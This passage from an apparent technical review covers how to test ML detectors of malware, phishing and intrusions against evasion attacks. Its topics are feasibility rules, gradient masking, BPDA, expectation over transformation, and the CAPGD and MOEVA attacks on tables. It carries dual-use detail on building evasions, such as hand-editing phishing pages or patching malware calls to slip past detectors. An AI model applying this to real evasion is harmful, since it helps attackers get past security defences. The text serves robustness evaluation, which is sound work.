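- The connection uses UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together, the rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. If the data happened to include no DNS over TCP, the method would forbid that too, even though real networks carry it. A tester would then miss any evasion that used DNS over TCP.

To guard against this, Sheatsley and colleagues used the loosest form of rule in their experiments. Each rule lists one value for every feature, and a record has to match at least one of them. The four connections above violate every rule of this form, so no rules would remain and every combination would pass, including SSH over UDP. Their real data had 10 or 11 features, and 5,330 rules remained for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing pages.

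Even so, up to 82% of the vectors that PGD produced broke the rules. The researchers then used a logic solver to repair them, allowing changes to up to a fifth of the features. The model classified many repaired vectors correctly, and the researchers counted those that the solver could not repair as failed attacks. Accuracy under attack rose by up to 34%, and the researchers concluded that domains with such rules are naturally more robust than images.

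Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack for tables with mixed feature types. The attack respects each feature's type and changes as few features as possible. On the phishing data, with rules of the same form, it produced valid evasions for 87.6% of records, while the attacks in the 2021 study reached at most 60%. Before any repair, 77.7% of its vectors satisfied the rules, compared with 3.3% for PGD. Much of the robustness that the 2021 study attributed to the domain therefore came from using an attack that suited the data poorly.

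Ben-Tov and colleagues also mined more expressive rules called denial constraints, which database researchers use to find errors in records. Each one lists conditions that cannot all be true at once. The mining software allows a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few corrupt records don't eliminate a useful rule.

Researchers have measured how good a set of rules is by counting how many unseen real records it accepted and how many deliberately corrupted ones it rejected. For example, they corrupted records in a bank's marketing data by assigning an earlier campaign's result to a client who had never been contacted.

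| Rules for the bank data | Real records accepted | Corrupted records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 rules of the 2021 form | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

The loose rule sets accept nearly every real record and most of the corrupted ones, while the tightest set rejects most real records. The set of 5,000 rules, which the researchers chose as the best compromise, still rejects about one real record in nine and accepts a quarter of the corrupted ones. The choice of rules greatly affected how robust the model appeared. The attack's success rate fell from about 78% under loose rules to 30% under the compromise set, although the model stayed the same.

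Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to edit the web addresses and code of 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the features their attack had chosen. For one page, they made the address one character longer, removed a digit from it and added an email function that never runs. The edited page looked the same and evaded detection. In the best case, they could build a working evasion for about 55% of the pages.

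The mined rules did not improve on that figure, since an attack that ignored them and changed only a few features did at least as well. The rules captured simple relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven pages is a small sample, but this part of the study tests whether the vectors can be turned into real pages.

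A vector can satisfy every mined rule and still be impossible to build, because mining finds only relations that appear in the data and that its rules can express. Mined rules also don't depend on the attacker's starting point. The record of any ordinary harmless website satisfies them, but an attacker who turned a phishing page into that website would no longer have a phishing page. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping each feature within the range seen for the same type of attack. This safeguard is weak because a record can have every feature in range and still combine them in a way that no working attack does.

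### Built objects beside feature vectors

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an attack's success remains when researchers make its changes in real programs. The attack targets a detector that runs each Windows program in a sandbox, an isolated machine for suspicious files, and examines the sequence of requests (API calls) the program makes to the operating system. The attack adds harmless calls to this sequence. The researchers then patched the malware to make those calls, ran it again and checked whether the new recording evaded the detector.

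The same malware makes different calls on different runs because of timing, network conditions or deliberate randomness. An evasion computed for one recording of those calls can therefore fail on the next run. In an experiment that edited only the recordings, adding up to 70% more calls, about 99% of them evaded detection.

Between 57% and 99% of runs of the patched programs passed, depending on the limits on added calls, though the 99% comes from just 73 runs. With the loosest limits, 57% of 1,414 runs passed when the attack used the longest recording of each program, and 65% of 1,571 passed when it used several recordings at once. Variation between runs may not explain the whole drop, because the patched programs could use only calls that the original malware already imported.

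Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also worked with real objects. The Gmail study got a modified malicious PDF delivered to a real inbox, and Li and colleagues edited working programs in a black-box attack on their own Windows detector. A working object that gets past a detector proves that an attacker can build an input that evades it, but the measured success rate depends on which edits the researchers implemented.

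Many studies of network intrusion detection, including those by Raj and colleagues and by Nassiri in 2026, test attacks only on feature vectors, without building the corresponding traffic. Such experiments can show that a model is brittle and which features it relies on too heavily, but not how often an intruder would get past it, because nobody knows what share of the vectors real traffic could produce.

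elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, make a broader case against these attacks. An intruder sends packets and never touches the vector that the defender's software computes from them. Making one packet larger changes the maximum packet size, but the change also has to survive every later processing step before it reaches the model. Outsiders generally cannot see the detector's verdicts either, so they cannot refine an attack by querying it. They can make blind changes, which give inconsistent results, or try a transfer attack. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that continuous retraining can weaken gradient attacks, even when the new training data contain no attacked inputs.

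Their objection about packets concerns whether an evasion exists, because a vector that no traffic can produce is outside the feasible set. It is a good reason not to treat feature-space success rates as estimates of real risk. The lack of feedback makes an evasion harder to find, and retraining shortens its useful life, but neither rules one out. Inconsistent results may also be good enough for an attacker who controls thousands of infected computers and needs only some of them to go unnoticed.

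### Testing whether the object still works

The easiest validity test is parsing, or checking that ordinary software can read the object. A PDF, for example, has to open in a viewer. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues used a proofreading service, which filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks.

After building the object, the tester should re-extract its features with the detector's own software and reclassify it. This catches side effects not predicted during the search. Pierazzi and colleagues did this for every finished app.

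Running a modified program in a sandbox gives more evidence that it still works, though the tester has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues ran each program five times before the change and five times after. They required every call that appeared in all the original runs to appear in at least one modified run. By this test, 89% of the programs kept their behaviour. The researchers call the figure a lower bound, since random variation can make a working program fail. But a program that breaks at a different point each time might still pass, because the test pools the modified runs and ignores the order of the calls.

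An attacker needs one file that both evades detection and still works, so the tester should report how many files do both. If the tester reports only that 65% of files evade detection and 89% still work, the share that does both could be anywhere from 54% to 65%.

Testers can check altered network traffic by replaying it, which is the equivalent of running a program. The tester sends the altered packets across a test network and has the monitoring software recompute the features. Sheatsley and colleagues note that this may be impossible because public datasets don't always include the original packets. Replay can show that the traffic passes the detector but not that the attack still works, because a recording doesn't react to what the other computer sends. To show that the attack still works, the tester has to run the malware and its controller on an isolated network, add the extra traffic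 and check that commands still arrive.

Each of these tests needs a comparison with the unmodified original. Some malware does almost nothing in a sandbox, and if the original is inactive, the tester can't tell whether the modification broke it. Digregorio and colleagues excluded programs that made fewer than 15 calls for this reason. The tester should also include a few deliberately broken objects, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with their corrupted records, because a test that accepts broken objects can't show that the others work.

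## How poor gradients make a model look robust

A tester can specify the attacker correctly, confirm that the altered objects work, and still miss evasions because following the gradient does not lead to them. This is called gradient masking. Rules about features can rule out changes in the direction of the gradient, and text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, but masking also occurs with images, where neither problem arises. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on masking, and better attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

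### What a useful gradient does

In a gradient attack, the attacker tries to lower a loss, such as the malware score g(x). The gradient helps only if it exists, points towards a lower loss on the real system, and stays informative for the length of a step.

Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output and multiplying the slopes of the operations along the way, so one operation with a slope of zero makes the whole product zero. Rounding to the nearest ten, for example, has a slope of zero at 23 because 23 and 23.1 both round to 20, even though moving from 23 to 26 changes the result to 30. Athalye and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong for this kind of reason. Gradients can also vanish or explode over long chains of operations. If each of 100 operations halves the slope, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each doubles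 it, the product is about 10³⁰.

A gradient can also exist but point the wrong way. Some defences have stochastic gradients because they alter each input at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next.

Even an exact gradient can be a useless guide to how the score changes over a whole step. For example, the one-feature score g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) falls as x falls, apart from a ripple of at most 0.01. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. An attack that follows this slope in steps of 0.1 would move x the wrong way almost half the time.

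### When the loss rounds to zero

Computer arithmetic can erase a gradient even when the model has no rounding step. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Attackers usually try to raise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

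Suppose a detector's "malicious" logit exceeds its "benign" logit by m = 120 − 30k, where k is the number of harmless components the attacker has added, up to five. With five additions, m is −30 and the file passes. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to k is

30 / (1 + eᵐ).

At the start, m is 120 and the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹. The usual 32-bit number format cannot store a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records zero, an error called underflow. The attack never changes the input, and the tester reports that the detector withstood it. The slope of m itself is −30 everywhere, so an attack that lowers m directly finds the evasion.

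A much smaller gap can also produce a zero gradient. When m is 20, the probability of "benign" is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which the computer can store. But the probability of "malicious" is one minus that amount, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit precision. If the software computes the gradient from one minus the probability of "malicious", it again gets zero.

Defensive distillation, a 2016 defence, produced networks with this kind of saturated softmax. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the defence's original style of evaluation and measured 95% robust accuracy. When they changed the attack to use the logits, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

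In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse these errors and correct them by rescaling the logits. An earlier version of their method divides all logits by the current gap between the top two and treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, the gap becomes 1 and the slope becomes (30/120) / (1 + e), or about 0.07, which the computer handles easily. The 2025 version recalculates the best scaled gap at every step. With two classes, the best gap is about 1.28, which gives a gradient less than 4% larger than a gap of 1 does. This may be why the two versions give almost the same results in their experiments.

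The effect of correcting numerical error in the gradients depends heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues ran 100-step attacks on 15 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One model kept 79.12% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy loss, but only 40.07% when it used a loss based on the difference between logits. For the other 14, switching to the logit-difference loss changed measured accuracy by anywhere from a 2.7-point drop to a 1-point rise, so it was sometimes the slightly weaker choice. Numerical error therefore explains one large overestimate and a few points elsewhere.

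### Approximating the backward pass

When an operation has no useful slope, the attacker can substitute the slope of a similar, smoother operation. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences clean the input with some function q before passing it to a network, and the cleaned input is close to the original. The attack then works as follows:

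1. Run the real system forwards, including q, and record its score.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient at the cleaned input q(x).
3. Treat the slope of q as 1, and use the network's gradient as if it were the gradient at x.
4. Take a step, project back into the feasible set and repeat.

Suppose q rounds x to the nearest ten and the score is 42 − q(x), so the score becomes negative and the attack succeeds once x rounds to 50. The attacker starts at x = 23, which rounds to 20 and scores 22. The true slope there is zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes x. BPDA uses a slope of −1 instead and raises x by 1 at each step. The score sometimes stays the same for ten steps, but at x = 46 the input rounds to 50 and the score falls to −8.

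The approximation belongs only in the backward pass. An attacker who removed the rounding from both passes would attack the score 42 − x and stop at x = 43, where that score is −1. The real system rounds 43 to 40, scores it 2 and still flags it. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another.

One case is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers built an attack for these discrete inputs, and it left the model with 50% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy under their own attack, but BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding does better, at about 50%. The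 model with the encoding had trained against the designers' weaker attack and learned to resist only that attack.

Attackers sometimes need a different approach when a chain of operations makes the gradient vanish. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs and found misclassified images that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version is imperfect and alters them, so they used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time and broke the defence only partly.

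### Averaging over randomness

Against a randomised defence, an attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which lowers the average loss over the defence's random choices. This average is written E[L(t(x))], where t is a random transformation of the input x and E is the average over all t. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient for each and updates the input using their mean.

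If five random draws give slopes of −3, 2, −4, 1 and −1, the mean is −1. An attacker who used only one of these draws would step the wrong way two times out of five. The attacker must use new draws at every step, because an attack on a few fixed draws can overfit to them. This overfitting occurred in the designers' own test of the resizing and padding defence.

Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers tested it with an attack that took one step along one random gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

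Averaging also helps with a deterministic model whose loss has ripples, as in the sine example. There the attacker averages the gradient over small random shifts of the input, which cancels the ripple and leaves a slope close to 1.

The tester of a randomised model also has to define a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues repeated some of their tests under a strict rule, counting an image as an evasion only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten. A more lenient rule suits an attacker who can keep resubmitting. If each submission has a 20% chance of evading the model, a test with one submission per input will measure 80% robust accuracy, but an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once 89% of the time. The threat model should therefore state how many tries the attacker has.

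### Six ways for an attack to fail

Pintor and colleagues sorted the failures of gradient attacks into six types and wrote an automatic check for each.

| Failure | The check fires when | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Use BPDA or avoid the unstable operation |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by at least 10%, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the gradients |
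| Discarded success | The final point fails, but an earlier point was an evasion | Return the best point |
| Incomplete search | The best loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Poor substitute | The input evades the substitute but not the real system | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Bad local minimum | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

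A tester runs the first two checks on ten inputs before starting the full attack, because a broken gradient would waste the computation. The tester runs the next three after the attack, and the last if the attack still fails and no other check has found a problem.

A programming fault can make an attack discard its successes. Many implementations of PGD return the last point they reached, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the four most widely used Python attack libraries of the time. It also affected an attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. MalConv still caught 26 of 100 malicious files under the attack, but for 12 files the software had found an evasion and discarded it. Keeping those evasions should have reduced the figure to about 14.

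To detect an incomplete search, the check tracks the lowest loss found so far. It divides the drop over the last ten steps by the total drop and fires if the result is 1% or more. If the loss has fallen from 10 to 2 and 0.4 of that fall came in the last ten steps, the ratio is 0.4/8, or 5%, and the attack needs more steps. But the check misses a search that never makes progress. With defensive distillation, the gradient is zero, so the loss never moves, the ratio is zero and the check doesn't fire.

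The substitute check can also raise a false alarm. It flags any input that fools the substitute but not the target, and a good attack would produce such inputs if the target were truly more robust. The check is most useful when the tester knows that the substitute leaves out part of the defence. For example, one defence compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them, but its designers had attacked the model without the compression.

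An attack is in a bad local minimum when every small step makes the loss worse or leaves it unchanged, although a better point exists further away. An attack can also get stuck when gradients are very small, if its step size is proportional to the gradient. Normalising the gradient to give every step a fixed length often solves this problem with small gradients.

Pintor and colleagues used the checks to re-evaluate seven defences from roughly 2016 to 2020, testing each on 100 images. The table gives robust accuracy. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD, and DLR is a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits.

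| Defence | Original style of evaluation | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
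| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

k-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so tiny changes to an image make its loss jump. The fixed attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 random shifts at each step. Two checks still fired afterwards, so the true accuracy may be below 9%. The ensemble needed no such ingenuity, since its designers had stopped after 10 steps and 100 were enough. The 77% and 1% for the detector cover only one of the several detectors in the published defence, and the fall does not show that the complete defence fails.

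Earlier researchers had already broken six of the seven, so those results show mainly that the checks would have caught known mistakes. The result for deep neural rejection is better evidence for the method, because nobody had previously reported a fault in that defense's evaluation. Pintor and colleagues also tested a network with ordinary adversarial training, which kept 48% accuracy and triggered none of the checks. They used 100 images, so the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

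### Combining losses and attacks

No single loss works best throughout that table. Cross-entropy fails completely against defensive distillation, where DLR succeeds, and the results are nearly reversed for the adversarial-image detector. Deep neural rejection gives almost equal scores to every class for images unlike its training data. This makes DLR's denominator extremely small, so the loss stops being informative.

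AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, therefore combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square, uses random search instead of gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which presents a review and testing framework, reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over 10 points.

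A fixed set of attacks can still miss evasions. At best, the two APGD attacks reduced k-winners-take-all to 28% accuracy, because neither averages over the ripples in its loss. Talluri also cites Margin Decomposition, an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It deals with another form of masking, in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and misdirects the search.

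The same attack can also perform very differently depending on its default settings. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image models, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image. One version of APGD scored 26%, against the original's 90.9%, because it defaulted to five restarts instead of one and used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the original scored 39.1% using cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% using DLR loss.

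Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors in the attack software. Several make the attack crash, for example when some of its starting points do not fool the model. A crash is easier to notice than a poor default loss or a discarded success, because those still produce a plausible number.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench normalise the gradient or project it linearly, so its size no longer determines the length of the step. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Both choices are sensible defaults for a tester, although the evidence for them comes from image models and is weak for attacks on files or traffic.

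### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification combines randomness with a long chain of operations. The defence adds noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise in many small steps and to try to remove the attacker's changes with it, before a classifier labels the result. An attacker who wants the true gradient has to work back through every step for each random draw.

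Talluri describes two mistakes in earlier evaluations. They computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion process, and they purified each image only once, although the outcome is random. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both mistakes in 2025 with a tool called DiffBreak, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified several copies of the image and took a majority vote. Another group reached the same conclusion with its own framework, DiffHammer.

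The two mistakes compound each other because a wrong gradient produces weaker evasions, and a single draw then misses some that would succeed on another. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws per input. The evidence covers only images, and nobody has yet run comparable tests on purification for sound or text.

### Surrogate gradients

Some networks have no useful gradient even without a defence. In a spiking neural network, each neuron adds up its inputs and sends a signal of 1 when the total crosses a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero on both sides of the threshold. Researchers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, an invented slope that is positive near the threshold. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, use a triangle:

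h(u) = max(γ − |u|, 0) / γ²

Here u is the distance from the threshold and γ is the width of the region with a gradient. If γ is 1, a neuron 0.2 from the threshold has a slope of 0.8, and a neuron 1.5 away has a slope of 0. Attacks on these networks use the same kind of invented slope, which is equivalent to BPDA.

Jiang and colleagues train a network to keep fewer neurons close enough to their thresholds to have a gradient, in order to make it more robust. When neither method used adversarial training, theirs reached 20.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack, compared with 8.55% for the best earlier method. This may be real robustness, since a neuron far from its threshold is less likely to flip when the input changes slightly. But the training also removes gradients that PGD uses, which would raise accuracy under the attack even if the network were no more robust.

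In their own tests, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network under PGD was 28.94% with one approximation of its gradient and 43.12% with another. Because the network was the same, 28.94% is the better upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a third approximation might lower it further. An attacker also doesn't have to use the triangle from training. A wider one would give a nonzero slope to the neurons that training pushed away from their thresholds.

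*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) deals with the same problem in a different defence. The defence takes an ordinary classifier's first guesses for a batch of images, averages the features of the images assigned to each class, and relabels every image according to the nearest average. The first guess can switch abruptly, which breaks the gradient. Wang found that the initial version appeared robust only because of this break, and that attacks on the underlying classifier defeated it. The final version also uses stable averages from the training data.

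Wang then tested the final version with BPDA, attacks on two smooth substitutes and the gradient-free Square attack, and took the lowest accuracy. The defence still improved existing models by 0.4 to 5.6 points. This is a much better test than a standard attack alone, but the gain is a difference between two upper bounds. The attack can target the original model directly but has to use approximations and substitutes for the new one. Missing a few more evasions in the new model could account for an improvement of a point or two.

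### Why passing the usual checks is not proof

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds evasions where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

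Any of these five signs is good evidence that the gradient attack has a fault. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. A transfer attack reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. But a test can show none of these signs and still miss most evasions.

Like *Fluently Lying*, which tested an object detector, Jiang and colleagues treat the weakness of transfer attacks as evidence against gradient masking, though they add further analysis. Suppose that evasions exist for 90 of 100 images. A white-box attack with poor gradients finds 30, and a transfer attack from a poor substitute finds 20. The white-box attack does better, as expected without masking, yet the two together miss at least 40. The comparison suggests masking only if the transfer attack beats the weakened white-box attack. Jiang and colleagues' substitute was a spiking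 network without the new training, which may be a poor match for the target.

Gradient-free attacks that query the target are a stronger check, because they don't depend on a substitute model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses one called SPSA to look for gradient masking in models that classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by changing the input in random directions and comparing the losses. It can therefore handle operations that the software cannot differentiate, such as rounding, if the changes are large enough to cross a jump.

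SPSA cannot cope with a flat loss. In the softmax example, the computed probability of "malicious" is exactly 1 both before and after the attacker adds a component. The difference is zero, so SPSA has no more information to guide its search than PGD does. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a flatter loss may explain their own models' robustness. A flat loss can mean that evasions are far away, or only that the search has no signal, and a method that follows differences in the loss has trouble distinguishing the two.

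Comparing attacks can miss mild gradient masking. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image models, flags a result when Square, a gradient-free attack, finds more evasions than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations because gradient-free attacks need far more computation to find evasions. Random sampling is an even weaker check, since evasions can be so rare that 100,000 samples include none.

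An attack can also pass the unlimited-budget test but perform poorly at small budgets. In AttackBench, the APGD implementation that scored 26% fooled the model on 98.8% of images when the change could be any size, but most of the changes it found were much larger than necessary. A weak attack usually does better as its budget grows, so a rising success rate shows only that the gradient carries some information.

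The checks can also fire when the error in an evaluation is small. Pintor and colleagues applied the unlimited-budget check to six further image defences. It fired on all six, so they called those evaluations unreliable. Yu and colleagues later tested models built with four of the same training methods. For three, AutoAttack's result was only two to three points below that of a simple cross-entropy attack, and for the fourth it was about eight points below. The check correctly indicated that the attacks could be improved, but not by how much.

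Comparing the loss on each input is more sensitive than comparing success rates. Suppose a random search reaches a malware score of 0.5 and the gradient attack stops at 3, but the detector still flags both files. The gradient attack has missed a better point, but a tester who compares only success rates won't notice because both attacks failed.

When the attacker is constrained, the unlimited-budget test has to lift the rules on allowed changes as well as the budget. With images, removing the budget is enough because the attacker can then submit any picture. An evasion certainly exists, so an attack that fails to find one must be faulty. But an attacker who can only add components to an Android app may have no evasion however many they add, as in the toy detector whose lowest reachable score was 1.3, so a failure there doesn't show that the gradient is bad. To test the gradient, the tester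 has to let the attack delete the malicious code or set features to any value. If the attack still cannot produce a "benign" label, the tester has to fix the attack's gradients or loss before its results under the real constraints are informative.

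## Searching for evasions inside the constraints

An attack that produces "benign" labels with the rules lifted may find no evasions once the tester restores the rules. In one test on botnet traffic, a gradient attack that had to obey 360 rules failed on every record against each of five neural networks. A gradient-free search evaded one of those networks on every record.

The experiments below use tables of features without creating the corresponding traffic or web pages, so a "valid" record is one that satisfies the written rules.

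### Why a sound gradient can lead nowhere

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 13 of 19 gradient attacks on tables as adaptations of image methods and suggests that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough. However, tables can have hundreds of constraints, compared with only a few for images.

Some features can take only discrete values. Suppose a record stores its protocol as three numbers, with TCP at 1 and UDP and ICMP at 0. A gradient attack might change these to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which the detector passes. Setting the largest number to 1 and the others to 0 gives TCP again, and the detector flags the record again.

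A step can also break a relation between features. Suppose a record has two counts of the same sent packets, a and b, which must be equal, and the malware score is

g = 5 − 3a + 2b.

The attack starts from the record (1, 1), which scores 4, and a record passes if its score is below zero. If both counts equal t, the score is 5 − t, so the valid record (6, 6) passes. The gradient is exact everywhere, but a step of size 1 against it adds 3 to a and subtracts 2 from b. This would make b equal to −1, and counts cannot be negative, so the attack sets b to 0 and reaches (4, 0). That record scores −7, but no traffic could produce it, and further steps only widen the gap between the counts.

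The valid inputs may also lie in separate regions. If a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months and only the 60-month term changes the model's decision, every small step from 36 leads to an invalid loan.

### Penalties, projection and repair

An attack can subtract a penalty from its objective for every broken rule. The penalty is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the violation:

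| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| u = v | \|u − v\| |
| u ≤ v | max(0, u − v) |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | The smaller penalty |

Suppose a loan record must have a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. A record with a term of 45 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of min(9, 15) + 2 = 11.

The result depends on the penalty's weight, λ. In the packet example, the attack minimises g + λ|a − b|. With λ = 1, each step from (4, 0) still raises a by 2 and pushes b down, so the attack never returns to a valid record. With λ = 3, it takes 11 steps to reach (7, 7), which passes, and nine of those steps go to bringing b back up to a. A penalty doesn't solve the problem of separate regions either, because it pulls a 40-month loan back towards 36 months unless the model's loss improves faster than the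 penalty grows.

Projection moves the record to the nearest valid record after each step. If two counts must be equal, it replaces both with their average. The first step leads to (4, −1), which becomes (1.5, 1.5), and the attack reaches (6, 6) after ten steps. Finding the nearest valid record is a standard problem when all the rules are linear and the features are continuous. Whole-number features, if-then rules and products of features make it much harder.

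Repair recomputes the features that depend on others. If the rule says b = a, the attack sets b to the new value of a after each step and moves from (1, 1) to (4, 4) and then (7, 7), which passes. But if the tester writes the same rule as a = b, the attack sets a to the new value of b, and both counts fall to zero and stay there. The tester can avoid this by substituting the rule into the score before computing the gradient. The score becomes 5 − a, and its gradient gives the correct direction.

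Repairing only once, at the end, can undo an evasion. The invalid record (4, 0) passes, but setting b equal to a gives (4, 4), which scores 1. The same happened to many of the vectors that Sheatsley and colleagues repaired.

### From CPGD to CAPGD

Simonetto and colleagues introduced constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, in their 2021 study. It maximises

L(x) = l(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

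where l is the loss of the model h on the correct label y, and the sum covers every rule ωᵢ. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = R( P( xₖ + ηₖ ∇L(xₖ) ) ).

Here ηₖ is the step size, P projects onto the points within distance ε of the original, and R repairs certain features. The projection enforces only the distance limit, so the attack relies on the penalties to satisfy most relations between features.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that CPGD's step sizes were one reason it was a weak attack. Their main comparison ran CPGD for ten steps. In a run of that length, the step size starts at 0.1ε, where ε is the permitted distance, and is divided by ten after each step. With a gradient of length 1, all ten steps together cover only about 11% of ε.

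Their adaptive version, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- It starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls. At set checkpoints, it looks at whether at least 75% of recent steps increased L and whether the best value has improved.
- It adds momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.
- It uses an improved repair after every step. For each broken rule of the form "feature = expression", it sets the feature to the value of the expression.
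- It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the distance limit, in case the original is surrounded by invalid records.

The researchers tested five neural networks on four datasets. They set ε = 0.5 and counted invalid records as failed attacks. On phishing data, a network called TabTransformer had 91.9% accuracy under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on every input where CPGD or another gradient attack did, and on 6,597 more.

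Which change matters depends on the data. CAPGD's adaptive step size lowered the accuracy of the network TabNet on hospital records from 42.3% to 10.2%. Repair at every step made a clear difference only on loan data, where it lowered TabNet's accuracy from 30.4% to 6.3%. That dataset includes a formula that determines the monthly instalment, and the repair handles rules of this kind.

### Evolutionary search

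MOEVA, also from the 2021 study, is a genetic algorithm. It combines and randomly changes a population of altered records to produce new ones, then selects which to keep based on three objectives: a low predicted probability for the correct class, a small distance from the original, and a small total penalty. In the 2024 tests, it produced 100 new candidates in each of 100 iterations, or 10,000 per input.

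The algorithm favours records that no other record beats on all three objectives, rather than adding the objectives together. An invalid record that fools the model can therefore survive alongside a valid one that doesn't, and their offspring may be valid and still fool the model. Random changes can also switch a loan's term directly from 36 months to 60. MOEVA needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it also works on random forests, which have no gradient.

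The selection step can discard successful evasions. On the loan data, extending the search from 100 to 1,000 iterations raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 10.5%, although a longer search should never find fewer evasions. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that the algorithm had discarded valid evasions to make room for other records. With a population ten times larger, the success rate only rose as the search was extended, but the search took 3.4 times as long. Saving every valid evasion as soon as it appears would fix the problem with less computation. Pintor and colleagues advise the same for gradient attacks that discard their successes.

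### The botnet data

The botnet dataset, CTU, uses Chernikova and Oprea's 756 features, 432 of which can be changed. Two of its 360 rules are equalities, each involving 90 features, that require two ways of counting the same packets to agree. Another 34 cap the average packet size at 1,500 bytes, and the other 324 enforce an order between statistics, for example that a minimum cannot exceed a maximum.

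The table gives robust accuracy with ε = 0.5.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA, 100 iterations | MOEVA, 200 | MOEVA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
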